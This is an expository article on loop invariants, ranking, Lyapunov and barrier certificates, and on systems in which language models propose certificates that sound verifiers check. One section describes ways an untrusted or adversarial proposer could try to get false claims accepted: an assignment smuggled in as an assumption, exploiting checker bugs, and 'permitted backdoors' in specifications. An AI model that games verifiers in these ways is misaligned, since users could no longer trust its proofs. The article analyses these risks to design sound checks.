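# Learned proposers of invariants and inductive certificates, and the verifiers that check them

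## Invariants, ranking functions, Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Program verification aims to prove mathematically that a program does what its programmers intend, whereas testing only shows this for the cases tried. Control theory has a similar aim for physical systems, such as proving that a controller will bring a drone back to level flight or keep a robot away from a wall. In both fields, a system can run forever and in infinitely many ways, so nobody can check its runs one at a time. The usual solution is a certificate, a formula or function of the system's state that meets a few conditions. Each condition concerns a single state or step, and together they imply the desired property for runs of any length.

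For decades people found certificates by hand or with algorithms that work only on restricted kinds of systems. In newer work, a neural network or large language model (the proposer) guesses a certificate, and a separate program (the verifier) checks it. Users don't need to trust the proposer, because a correct verifier rejects any false certificate.

### A program that must never reach 700

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, a system that asks language models for certificates of this kind, illustrate the task with a program small enough to check by hand:

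```
x := 3
repeat any number of times:  x := x + 7
x must never equal 700
```

Let x be an integer of unlimited size. The program is safe because x takes the values 3, 10, 17 and so on, reaches 696 after 99 steps, and then goes to 703. We want to prove safety by a method that also works when the answer is less obvious.

The standard method goes back to Robert Floyd and to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published in 1969. Suppose P holds before a loop "while B do S", and one wants Q to hold when the loop ends. In present-day notation {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before S runs, then Q holds afterwards, provided that S finishes. To prove {P} while B do S {Q}, find a formula I, the loop invariant, that meets three proof obligations:

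- Initiation: P ⇒ I. The invariant holds when the loop begins.
- Consecution: {I ∧ B} S {I}. One pass through the loop body preserves it.
- Safety: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. When the loop stops, the invariant implies the desired result.

Hoare's rule of iteration has consecution as its only premise. Initiation and safety come from his rules of consequence, which let one replace a precondition with a stronger one and a result with a weaker one. The names also vary. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses "establishment", "preservation" and "post-condition" for initiation, consecution and safety.

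The running program has no loop condition B, because the loop may stop at any time, and its property must hold throughout. A second way of writing the obligations suits it better. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, describes a system by a formula Init for its starting states, a formula Tr(x, x′) linking each state x to its possible successors x′, and a property P:

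- Init(x) ⇒ I(x)
- I(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) ⇒ I(x′)
- I(x) ⇒ P(x)

Here Init is x = 3, Tr is x′ = x + 7, and P is x ≠ 700. If all three implications hold for all values of x and x′, then I holds at the start and after every step, by induction on the number of steps, and P holds wherever I does.

The candidate x > 0 passes initiation because it holds at 3, and it passes consecution because adding 7 to a positive number gives a positive number. It fails safety because 700 is also positive, so it is an inductive invariant but too weak. As Wei and colleagues remark, correct invariants are easy to produce, since any universally true condition qualifies, but a proof needs one strong enough to exclude the bad states.

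The property itself, x ≠ 700, fails differently. It holds at 3, trivially implies what we want, and is true throughout every run, but it fails consecution because 693 satisfies it and 693 + 7 = 700 does not. No run visits 693, which is a multiple of 7, but consecution ranges over every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not. *CIll* (2026) states more generally that if a property is true but not inductive, every counterexample to consecution is an unreachable state, since a reachable one would lead in one more step to a real violation.

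The formula x mod 7 = 3, which says that x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, passes every check. The number 3 leaves remainder 3, adding 7 doesn't change the remainder, and 700 = 7 × 100 leaves remainder 0. Another formula that works is x > 0 together with the hundred exclusions x ≠ 7, x ≠ 14 and so on up to x ≠ 700. If x > 0, then x + 7 cannot be 7, and if x ≠ 7, then x + 7 cannot be 14, and so on up the list. This formula is an equally valid proof, but it would need a million exclusions if 700 were replaced by 7 million.

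Definitions of "inductive invariant" differ somewhat. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) defines it as a formula that satisfies initiation and consecution, so x > 0 qualifies. Shoham's definition also requires safety.

Strengthening a property to make it inductive can require a fact about a variable that the property does not mention. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example in which x and y start at 1, and each step simultaneously replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but it is not inductive, because the unreachable state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and leads to y = 0. Adding x ≥ 0 makes it inductive, and one can prove x ≥ 0 first and use it as a lemma. If each step instead replaces both variables with x + y, neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, but their conjunction is, so a proposer has to find both at once.

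All of this depends on x being a mathematical integer. Hoare listed several things a computer might do when a number outgrows its storage, one of which is to wrap round to zero. The program is unsafe on a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap in this way. Since 7 and 2³² have no common factor, repeatedly adding 7 eventually produces every value, and x equals 700 after 3,681,400,639 steps. The proof by remainders fails at the first wrap because 2³² is not a multiple of 7. A certificate proves something about the model that the obligations describe, so someone has to check that the model matches the machine.

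### Loops that stop

Hoare also pointed out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. A loop that runs for ever satisfies {P} S {Q} for any Q whatever, because the triple promises something only if the loop finishes. Termination needs a certificate of its own, the ranking function, which Furia and colleagues call a loop variant. Take the countdown

```
while n > 0 do n := n − 1
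```

with n an integer, and let r(n) = n. A ranking function r assigns an integer to each state, and for every state s in which the invariant I and the loop condition B hold, with s′ the state after one pass, it must satisfy

- r(s) > 0
- r(s′) < r(s)

The course notes in the University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* set out the same two conditions beside the obligations for the invariant. Positive integers cannot fall for ever, so the loop must stop. With real numbers the argument collapses: halving a positive number makes it smaller every time and never brings it to zero. Furia and colleagues therefore require the values to come from a well-founded set, one in which every decreasing sequence is finite. (For real-valued r, a drop of at least some fixed amount per step does the job.)

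These conditions include the invariant I because a candidate ranking function may not decrease in every state. If the loop body were n := n − d, for example, n would decrease only when d is positive, so one would have to prove the invariant d ≥ 1 before using n as a ranking function.

### Systems that move continuously

A physical system changes at every instant, and control theorists describe it by a differential equation ẋ = f(x), where x is now a vector of real numbers (positions, speeds, angles) and ẋ is its rate of change. An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = 0, where the system stays put. The question is what happens after a small push. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of neural methods, give the classical conditions for a Lyapunov function V, a differentiable function from states to real numbers:

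- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x
- dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every x

The method is useful because one can compute ∇V(x) · f(x), the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x, without solving the differential equation. If the conditions hold, the equilibrium is stable, meaning that a run that starts close enough stays close. If dV/dt is strictly negative everywhere except at x*, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so nearby runs also converge to it. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy that the system keeps losing. For the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x, V(x) = x² works, since dV/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x².

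Many controllers act at regular ticks, and there the model is a map x′ = f(x) from one tick to the next. For a continuous function V the conditions at x* and away from it stay the same, and a difference replaces the derivative:

- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than x*

With f(x) = x/2 and V(x) = x², the difference V(f(x)) − V(x) is x²/4 − x² = −¾x². Unlike a ranking function, V may decrease forever without reaching zero. This is acceptable because the claim is only that the system approaches the equilibrium.

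In practice, V often meets the conditions only on a bounded region around x*, and a run that starts in this region may leave it and never return. However, a run cannot leave a set {x : V(x) ≤ k} that lies wholly inside the region, because V would have to increase. The conditions therefore guarantee that every state in such a set belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

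A barrier function is a certificate for safety. Given a set X₀ of starting states and a set Xᵤ of unsafe ones, it is a differentiable function h with

- h(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀
- h(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ
- dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x) ≤ −α(h(x)) for every x

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, commonly just a positive constant times h. On the boundary, where h(x) = 0, the last condition reduces to dh/dt ≤ 0, so a run that starts where h ≤ 0 cannot cross. Some authors reverse the sign and make h positive on the safe side. For ẋ = −x with starting states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2, take h(x) = x² − 2. It is at most −1 on the starting states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones, and dh/dt = −2x² = −2h(x) − 4, which is below −2h(x).

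A barrier function is close to a loop invariant. In discrete time, it is enough that h(x) ≤ 0 implies h(f(x)) ≤ 0, and the formula "h(x) ≤ 0" is then exactly an inductive invariant strong enough to exclude the unsafe states. Lyapunov functions also supply barriers because, as Dawson and colleagues note, the system cannot leave any set {x : V(x) ≤ k}.

### Finding a certificate and checking one

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, puts all these objects under one description. There is a proof rule, a theorem of the form "if a function with such-and-such properties exists, the system has the property we want", and there is a certificate, a particular function with those properties. In symbols, each proof rule asks whether

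∃c ∀x Φ(c, x)

is true: is there a certificate c such that for every state x (and successor x′, where there is one) the conditions Φ hold? The rules give sufficient conditions. Failure to find a c does not show that the system is unsafe or unstable, unless a further theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the property holds.

Most of the difficulty is in finding c. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (2023) restates the known result that the strongest polynomial invariant is computable for loops with a single path and linear updates, although synthesising loop invariants is uncomputable in general. The running example is such a loop, but its strongest polynomial invariant in x alone is trivial, because x takes infinitely many values and no nontrivial polynomial equation in x holds at all of them. Adding a variable k that counts the steps gives a useful equation, x = 3 + 7k, from which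 x ≠ 700 follows because 697 is not divisible by 7.

Shoham proved a sharper negative result about formulas built from linear inequalities over the integers. Her example program takes a positive integer x, computes y₁ = x² by repeatedly adding x in one loop, computes y₂ = 2x² the same way in a second loop, and asserts y₂ = 2y₁. The assertion always holds, but no linear formula is an inductive invariant that proves it. Such a formula is a finite "or" of convex pieces, and the program can reach infinitely many states between the two loops. Some piece must therefore contain two of those states with even inputs, and so also the state halfway between them. For inputs 2 and 4, the halfway state has x = 3, y₁ = 10 and six additions left, so the program would end with y₂ = 18 and violate the assertion, because 2y₁ = 20.

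To prove undecidability, Shoham runs this program alongside a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can simulate any other. The combined system has a linear invariant exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a linear invariant exists would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Once somebody supplies c, what remains is "for every x, Φ(c, x)", and for this verifiers commonly use an SMT solver. The letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories, which Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define as the problem of deciding whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to a logical theory. In plainer terms, the solver looks for values of the variables that make a formula true, where symbols such as + and < have their ordinary arithmetical meaning. To check a statement about all states, the verifier gives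 the solver its negation and so asks for a counterexample. For consecution the query is I(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) ∧ ¬I(x′), and two candidates from the running program come out like this:

```
x ≠ 700      and  x' = x + 7  and  x' = 700        →  sat, with x = 693
x mod 7 = 3  and  x' = x + 7  and  x' mod 7 ≠ 3    →  unsat
```

A result of "sat" means that some values violate the obligation, and the solver can supply them. In Z3, a widely used solver, the command for this is get-model. "Unsat" means that no values satisfy the query, so the obligation holds for every state, even if there are infinitely many. A candidate passes when the queries for all its obligations return "unsat".

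The remaining answer is "unknown". cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, the documentation of another solver, gives two possible reasons. The solver's procedure may be incomplete for that class of formula, or the solver may have run out of a resource such as time. Complete procedures exist for linear integer arithmetic, so in principle only a lack of resources can prevent an answer there. No algorithm can settle every query once formulas multiply integer variables together, and real-valued functions such as neural networks need specialised solvers. Checking can therefore be hard too, but an "unknown" neither proves nor refutes the candidate, and reporting it as such is not an error.

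Some verifiers instead use a proof assistant, such as Lean. A person or a program writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Because the proof assistant does not have to find the proof itself, it can check mathematics well beyond what an SMT solver can settle automatically.

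## Why an unreliable proposer cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim

Suppose a language model proposes x mod 7 = 3 for the running program and a verifier accepts it. The model may have worked the formula out, remembered it or guessed. The proof that x never equals 700 is equally good in each case, for a reason that takes only a few lines to state. As before, let Φ(c, x) stand for the obligations that a certificate c must meet at a state x, and assume that

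- if the verifier accepts c, then Φ(c, x) is true for every x;
- if Φ(c, x) is true for every x, then the system has the property.

Therefore, if the verifier accepts c, the system has the property. Both assumptions apply to every possible c, including one that an adversary designed to get past the verifier, so the conclusion does not depend on where c came from or what its author wanted.

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) builds this guarantee into its definitions. A learner is any function that takes the feedback so far and returns a hypothesis. The verifier, called the "teacher", must return an empty sample if the hypothesis is correct and a sample that rules it out if it is wrong. An empty sample rules nothing out, so the teacher can never return one for a wrong hypothesis, whatever the learner does. The teacher can check a proposed invariant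 without knowing a correct one in advance, because it only needs the conditions that make a formula an invariant.

### Two queries and three rules

*Quokka*, the system of Wei and colleagues, applies the argument to programs with a verifier that may itself give up. The verifier V(𝒫, A, p) takes a program 𝒫, a set A of assumptions and a claim p about some point in the program. It returns T (proved), F (refuted) or U (inconclusive). To assume a formula, *Quokka* inserts a statement that ends any run arriving there with the formula false. For a candidate q and a goal p*, it sends two queries:

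- d_a = V(𝒫, ∅, q): does q hold in every run, with nothing assumed?
- d_b = V(𝒫, {q}, p*): does the goal hold in every run, if runs that violate q stop there?

The verifier can find further invariants on its own, so q has to be true in every run but need not be inductive. Three rules turn the two answers into a verdict:

| Rule | d_a | d_b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC-FALSE | anything | F | F |
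| DEC-PROP | T | T or U | same as d_b |
| DEC-U | F or U | T or U | U |

Exactly one rule applies to each of the nine possible pairs of answers. Wei and colleagues prove that the verdicts T and F are correct if V's conclusive answers are correct.

Only DEC-PROP can produce the verdict T, and only when d_a and d_b are both T. Since d_a is T, q holds in every run of the original program, so the inserted assumption never stops a run. The program therefore has the same runs with the assumption as without it, and because d_b is T, the goal holds in all of them.

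The verdict F comes only from DEC-FALSE. When that rule applies, some run of the program with the assumption violates the goal. An assumption can cut runs short, but it cannot add a run or change a value, so the original program has the same run up to the violation. This holds whether or not q is true, so DEC-FALSE ignores d_a.

The running program illustrates both halves if we change the goal to "x must never equal 710", which is false because x reaches 710 after 101 steps. Let the candidate be x < 700. It is false, because x goes from 696 to 703, but assuming it stops the run at 703, before x reaches 710. So d_b is T, and a system that checked only d_b would report a proof of the false goal. The other query returns F, so the verdict is U. The candidate x < 1000 is also false, but the run reaches 710 before the assumption stops it, so d_b is F and the verdict is F, which is correct.

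### Four premises

The argument needs more than a correct verifier if it is to tell us something about a real system. It has four premises:

- The verifier's "proved" answers are correct.
- The proof rule is a theorem.
- The obligations describe the real system and the intended property.
- The proposer can change none of these things.

The premise about the verifier concerns only its "proved" answers (and its "refuted" ones, if users rely on those too), so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a project in which AI agents write checkers for solver output, Philipp (2026) notes that rejecting a correct certificate reduces coverage but never soundness. Wrong acceptances do occur, and Philipp reports false "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including Z3.

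A verifier that makes no mistakes can still accept a false claim if its proof rule is wrong. Suppose a simplified rule for barrier functions requires dh/dt ≤ 0 only where h(x) = 0. Consider the system ẋ = 1, which starts at x = −1 and is unsafe from x = 1 onwards, and let h(x) = x³. Then h is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe states, and dh/dt = 3x² is zero at x = 0, the only point where h is zero. Every obligation of the simplified rule holds, yet the system becomes unsafe after two units of time. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) built *LLM2Cert*, in which a language model proposes Lyapunov and barrier functions, and proved each of its rules in Lean to guard against such errors. Its barrier rule for continuous time requires a strict inequality on the boundary, which x³ fails.

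Nobody can prove in the same way that the formulas match the real system and the intended property, because that premise compares a formula with something outside mathematics. The proof by remainders is correct for unlimited integers but does not establish the claim for a machine whose integers wrap around. Philipp distinguishes the integrity of a specification from its correctness. His tools are meant to stop the agents from editing a specification after review, but if a wrong specification passes review, the tools will protect it just as well.

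A single character can let the proposer interfere with the check. In C, `x == 3` tests whether x is 3, while `x = 3` sets x to 3 and counts as true. If a model proposed `x = 3` as an invariant and *Quokka* inserted it at the top of the loop, x would go back to 3 on every pass and take only the values 3 and 10. Both queries would return T, and *Quokka* would report that x never equals 710. The soundness proof fails because the inserted "assumption" changes a value. Wei and colleagues therefore reject candidates that contain assignments or operators such as `++` before the verifier sees them. They also ask the model in the prompt not to modify variables, but soundness cannot depend on an untrusted proposer complying. A list of forbidden symbols is a fairly weak defence too, since a function call can also change variables in C. A list of permitted expressions would be easier to justify.

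Cao and colleagues fix more in advance. Their software generates the obligations from the candidate and the original problem, and neither changes during the proof search. When an obligation goes to Lean, the model may write only the body of the proof, not the definitions or the theorem. An audit then rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. Such software protections can have flaws. When Philipp tested his own with planted attacks, they initially failed to block two of three edits to a protected specification, although no forged proof passed the checker.

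### What a bad proposer can still cost

A bad proposer can leave true properties unproved. It can also waste time, since a solver may run until it times out on a useless candidate. In a sample of 50 time-outs that Wei and colleagues read by hand, 19 candidates merely repeated the assertion. The same asymmetry holds in *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which looks for infinite algebraic counterexamples and proves them in Lean. The paper reports that its search code may miss a result or write a file that Lean rejects, but cannot make a false theorem pass.

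There is a further cost when the proposer supplies something that people will go on to use. For the running program it hardly matters whether the model proposes x mod 7 = 3 or the list of a hundred exclusions, because both prove the same fact about the same program and nobody needs either afterwards. A controller is different. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a two-dimensional system must stay out of a disc, and the model proposes a barrier function, 1 − x₁² − x₂², together with the control laws −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²). (Their barrier functions are positive on the safe side.) The verifier checks that

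- both control inputs stay between −1 and 1;
- the barrier function is non-negative on the starting states;
- it is negative on the disc;
- it increases wherever it is zero.

The check does not cover energy, wear or whether the system does anything useful. Many controllers would pass it, and the proposer picks one. Even if it picks badly, or has been trained to favour a particular kind, every accepted claim is still true. Philipp considers a malicious version, a "permitted backdoor" that the specification allows, and concludes that only a review of the specification can stop it.

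Abate describes certificates that guarantee only that a suitable action exists in every state, which leaves the proposer less choice. An optimiser can then choose the actions for an objective that the users write. The proposer still has some influence, because the certificate limits which actions are available.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Because a sound checker rejects every false candidate, users can simply keep asking. If each try has probability p of producing a valid certificate, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in N tries is

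1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.05 and N = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A proposer that is wrong 19 times out of 20 will therefore usually succeed within 50 attempts, and its failures waste only the time needed to generate and check them.

The benefit of repeated tries depends on how independent they are. If "right 5% of the time" means that a model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, 50 tries are no better than one. Real proposers presumably fall between this case and full independence.

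Now suppose the checker accepts one in every 1,000 false candidates. Over 1,000 independent false candidates, the probability of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That error rate is too high for a system that tries thousands of candidates, even if it seems tolerable for one.

How much a given acceptance is worth also depends on how hard the problem is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on sampling with imperfect verifiers, gives the probability that an accepted answer is false as

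(1 − α)ε/ρ

This is Bayes' rule, where α is the probability that a proposal is correct, ε is the probability that the verifier accepts a false one, and ρ is the probability that it accepts a proposal, correct or not. If ε is 0.001 and the verifier accepts every correct proposal, about 1.9% of accepted proposals are false when 5% of proposals are correct, and about 91% are false when only one in 10,000 is correct. Users most need the right answer when the program has a bug that makes the property false. In that case no valid certificate exists, so every acceptance is a mistake.

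People who sample programs until one passes a set of tests often face this problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, cautioned that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass wrong programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show that more sampling cannot lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong, so it cannot raise accuracy beyond a certain limit, however many samples are drawn. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

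The rate of one in 1,000 can also change. A bug in a checker normally gives the same candidate the same verdict every time, so the rate depends on which candidates the proposer sends. A proposer trained to win acceptances may learn to send candidates that trigger the bug. This could make the rate much higher, and tests on ordinary mistakes would not reveal it. A sound checker avoids this problem because it accepts no false claim, whether the proposer's error is accidental or deliberate.

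### The trusted base

All this seems only to move trust from the proposer to the checker and the specification. The move is worthwhile mainly because the trusted base, meaning everything that users must still trust, can stay the same when models are replaced, and because parts of it can be small.

Proof assistants deliberately keep the proof checker small. *Generative Logic* (2025) defines the de Bruijn criterion, which a system satisfies if a small program can check its proofs independently. Two designs are common. In the LCF design, only a small core (the kernel) can create an object of the type "theorem", as *ProofSketcher* (2026) explains, so every theorem must come from the kernel's inference rules. In the other, which Lean follows, search programs produce a complete proof as data for the kernel to check. A language model can do the searching in either design.

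*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, which is small enough for people to audit. But a small kernel is not automatically sound, as *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out. The patent paper also says, in the kernel's favour, that the Lean4Lean project has verified it, but Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, claims a correctness proof only for parts of the kernel, and the work uncovered a soundness bug. A second kernel helps, but not always. In the case that *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes, an older version of an independent checker accepted the same false proof because of an unrelated bug.

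SMT solvers are a harder case because they are large programs. Anyone can check a "sat" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formula, but "unsat", on which acceptance depends, normally comes with nothing to inspect. One remedy is to make the solver write down its reasoning. Philipp illustrates LRAT, a proof format for formulas whose variables are only true or false, with four clauses that cannot all hold:

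1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The LRAT proof adds two lines. Line 5 derives "a" and cites clauses 1 and 2. If a were false, clause 1 would make b true, and clause 2 would then be false. Line 6 derives a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Since a is true, clause 3 makes b true, and clause 4 is then false. A checker can follow the citations without searching, so it can be small enough to verify.

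Philipp extended Z3 to write comparable proofs for arithmetic and other theories. AI agents wrote the checkers and their soundness proofs, which a proof assistant and a program verifier then checked. Of 3,726 queries from 20 software packages, the checkers accepted Z3's reasoning on 3,710. The other 16 involved fixed-width machine numbers, so a different solver wrote those proofs and a separate verified checker accepted them. The packages were the checkers themselves and small examples from the same project, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. *Keel* (2026) takes a similar approach inside the Linux operating system, using a small certificate checker. The developers wrote its soundness proof with AI tools and checked it in Lean.

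Most current systems still rely on a mixture of checkers. In the certificates that Cao and colleagues accepted, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations and only 43 went to Lean, so the solvers must be trusted as well as Lean's kernel. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware design in which Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files. A separate tool checks equivalence for two later steps, on the way to the circuit, because the kernel can check only steps expressed in Lean's language, and Lean had no general way to read the hardware description language.

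The statement of the theorem always remains in the trusted base. The Lean reference manual describes Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and has the kernel check it again outside the sandbox. It then compares the theorem with the one in a file that the user trusts, so that a proposer cannot prove an easier statement and present it as the original. According to the manual, the check is meaningful only if the sandbox is secure and the statement in the trusted file is correct. In the running example, someone still has to read "x′ = x + 7" and "x ≠ 700" and judge whether they correctly describe the program and the requirement.

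## How counterexamples guide the next guess

When an SMT solver refutes a candidate, the values it finds usually rule out many other candidates too. If the state 700 refutes one proposed invariant for the running program, it refutes every formula that is true at 700. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop that uses this fact.

The task, as before, is to find a c such that Φ(c, x) holds for every x. CEGIS replaces "every x" with a finite list of the values that have refuted earlier candidates:

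```
E := empty list
repeat
    learner:   find a c such that Φ(c, e) holds for every e in E
    verifier:  look for an x such that Φ(c, x) is false
    if there is no such x, return c
    otherwise add x to E
```

Searching directly for a c that works for every x would mean searching over c and x at once. CEGIS splits this into two simpler searches that ordinary solvers can attempt. Löding and colleagues describe how Sketch, a tool that fills in the missing parts of a program, uses a solver for both. One query finds expressions that work on all inputs collected so far, and the other looks for an input on which they fail. The learner can also be a neural network, which uses the counterexamples as extra training points, or a language model, which receives them in its prompt.

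Each counterexample rules out the candidate it refutes, so a learner whose guesses are consistent with all previous counterexamples never proposes the same candidate twice. Löding and colleagues also require "honesty", meaning that no counterexample may rule out a correct certificate. This is difficult to achieve for invariants.

### Positive examples, negative examples and pairs

If a candidate fails initiation, the verifier returns a starting state that the candidate excludes. Every valid invariant must include that state, so it is a positive example. If a candidate fails safety, the verifier returns a bad state that every valid invariant must exclude, which is a negative example. If a candidate fails consecution, the verifier returns a pair of states (s, s′) such that one step leads from s to s′ and the candidate includes s but excludes s′.

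Suppose the learner proposes "x mod 7 = 3 or x = 5" for the running program, and the verifier returns (5, 12). The learner could remove 5 or add 12, and either change can lead to a proof. The invariant "x mod 7 = 3" excludes both states, while "x is not divisible by 7", which is also valid, includes both. The verifier would therefore not be justified in labelling 5 negative, which would rule out "x is not divisible by 7", or in labelling 12 positive, which would rule out "x mod 7 = 3".

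Löding and colleagues prove that the problem is general. An honest verifier that returns only positive and negative examples can exist only if the correct answers are exactly the sets that include one fixed set of states and exclude another. Invariants do not fit this description. Every invariant for the example program includes 3, 10, 17 and so on, and excludes 700, 693, 686 and so on. Adding 5 to the set of reachable states gives a set that also meets both conditions but is not inductive.

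Garg, Löding, Madhusudan and Neider proposed ICE learning in 2014 to solve this problem. The name refers to implication counterexamples. An ICE sample contains

- positive examples, which the invariant must include;
- negative examples, which it must exclude;
- implications, which are pairs (s, s′) such that an invariant that includes s must also include s′.

Labels spread along the pairs. If s is positive, so is s′, and if s′ is negative, so is s. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl, 2022) describes a version of the loop that stops with an error if a state becomes both positive and negative. This happens only when the program is unsafe. If the goal were "x must never equal 17", for example, the sample might contain the positive state 3, the pairs (3, 10) and (10, 17), and the negative state 17. The sequence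 3, 10, 17 is then a run that violates the goal.

### What generalisation contributes

Let the learner start with "true" and exclude only the states that the counterexamples force it to exclude. On the running program it proceeds as follows:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Newly negative |
|---|---|---|
| true | 700 | 700 |
| x ≠ 700 | (693, 700) | 693 |
| x ≠ 700 and x ≠ 693 | (686, 693) | 686 |

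This retreat never ends, because after 7 come 0, −7, −14 and so on. If every candidate also contains "x ≥ 3", the retreat ends after 100 exclusions. The last state excluded is 7, whose only predecessor, 0, already violates "x ≥ 3". Working forwards doesn't help, because there is always another reachable state to add. The pair (3, 10) refutes "x = 3", and the pair (10, 17) then refutes "x = 3 or x = 10".

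A different learner might respond to the first counterexample with "x is not divisible by 7". This excludes 700 and passes every check, so the loop ends with the second candidate. This learner had seen only 700, as the first had, but it excluded every multiple of 7 rather than that number alone. Going from a single state to a class of states is called generalisation, and here it requires a language in which the learner can express divisibility.

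A counterexample can also lead the learner to a bad guess. The formula x < 700 excludes 700 too, but x exceeds 700 when the program runs. The verifier might refute this candidate with the pair (695, 702). Neither state is reachable, and the learner cannot tell from them that every upper bound would fail.

The savings can be much larger than a factor of 100. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with an n-bit number that starts at zero. Each step adds an even number, wrapping round on overflow, and the bits must never all be 1. Exactly one of the fixed settings c₁, …, cₙ is true, and if it is cᵢ, then bit i counts as the lowest. The number is always even, so an invariant with n clauses suffices: for each i, if cᵢ is true, then bit i is 0. A learner that excludes one state at a time would have to exclude every odd number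 for every choice of lowest bit, which is n·2ⁿ⁻¹ states, or about 69 billion for 32 bits.

Feldman and colleagues compare this with PDR-1, a simplified form of the symbolic algorithm IC3. To exclude a state, PDR-1 starts with a full description of it, such as "c₁ is true, c₂ is false, bit 1 is 1, bit 2 is 1, ...". It then tries to delete each condition in turn, and keeps a deletion if no state reachable in at most one step satisfies the remaining conditions. In the example, this may leave only "c₁ is true and bit 1 is 1", and excluding that combination gives a whole clause of the invariant. PDR-1 needs about n² queries, or roughly 1,000 for 32 bits.

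The one-step test works here because the system can reach every even number in one step. In the running program, only 3 and 10 are reachable in at most one step, so a learner using the test could wrongly exclude everything above 10, including the reachable state 17.

### Houdini

Houdini avoids free invention altogether. It receives a finite pool of candidate conditions, starts with the conjunction of all of them, and deletes those that counterexamples refute. Let the pool for the running program be

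- x ≥ 3
- x is odd
- x < 100
- x ≠ 700
- x is not divisible by 7

All five conditions hold at 3. The pair (3, 10) refutes "x is odd", so Houdini deletes it. The pair (95, 102) then refutes "x < 100". The remaining three conditions are inductive together and exclude 700, so the proof is complete. Houdini keeps x ≠ 700 only because "x is not divisible by 7" excludes 693, which steps to 700.

Houdini treats the second state of every pair (s, s′) as a positive example, even if neither state is reachable. This is correct for conjunctions from a fixed pool because, as Löding and colleagues explain, Houdini always proposes the strongest conjunction that fits the sample. Any other conjunction that fits is weaker, so it also includes s and must therefore include s′.

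With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible conjunctions, but each refutation deletes at least one condition, so Houdini finishes within n + 1 rounds (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017, *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*). It always reaches the largest inductive subset of the pool, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. If that subset does not imply safety, no conjunction from the pool is a valid invariant. If the pool lacked "x is not divisible by 7", for instance, the pair (693, 700) would refute x ≠ 700, and Houdini would end with x ≥ 3, which is inductive but too weak to imply safety.

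### Decision trees

Some programs need an invariant that contains "or". Bouajjani and colleagues use this example, in which t never changes:

```
j := 2,  k := 0
repeat any number of times:
    if t = 0 then  j := j + 4
    else           j := j + 2,  k := k + 1
k = 0 or j = 2k + 2 must always hold
```

The property itself is not inductive. It holds at j = 0, k = 0, t = 1, but one step leads to j = 2, k = 1, where it fails. One invariant that works is "t = 0 and k = 0, or t ≠ 0 and j = 2k + 2".

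A decision tree can represent such a formula. Each inner node tests a condition, called an attribute, and each leaf has the label + or −. A state satisfies the formula if its path ends at a + leaf. For the invariant above, the root tests t = 0, one branch tests k = 0, and the other tests j = 2k + 2.

Standard tree learners pick the attribute that best separates positive from negative examples, split the sample, and repeat on each part. The ICE version must also deal with states that occur in implication pairs but have no label yet. If a part contains only positive and unlabelled states, the learner makes it a positive leaf and labels all its states positive. It then spreads these labels along the implications, which can affect other parts of the tree. In a small example from Bouajjani and colleagues, the state (0, 2) becomes positive this way, and an implication from (0, 2) to (4, 0) makes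 (4, 0) positive too. Because (4, 0) lies among negative states, the learner has to split that part of the tree again.

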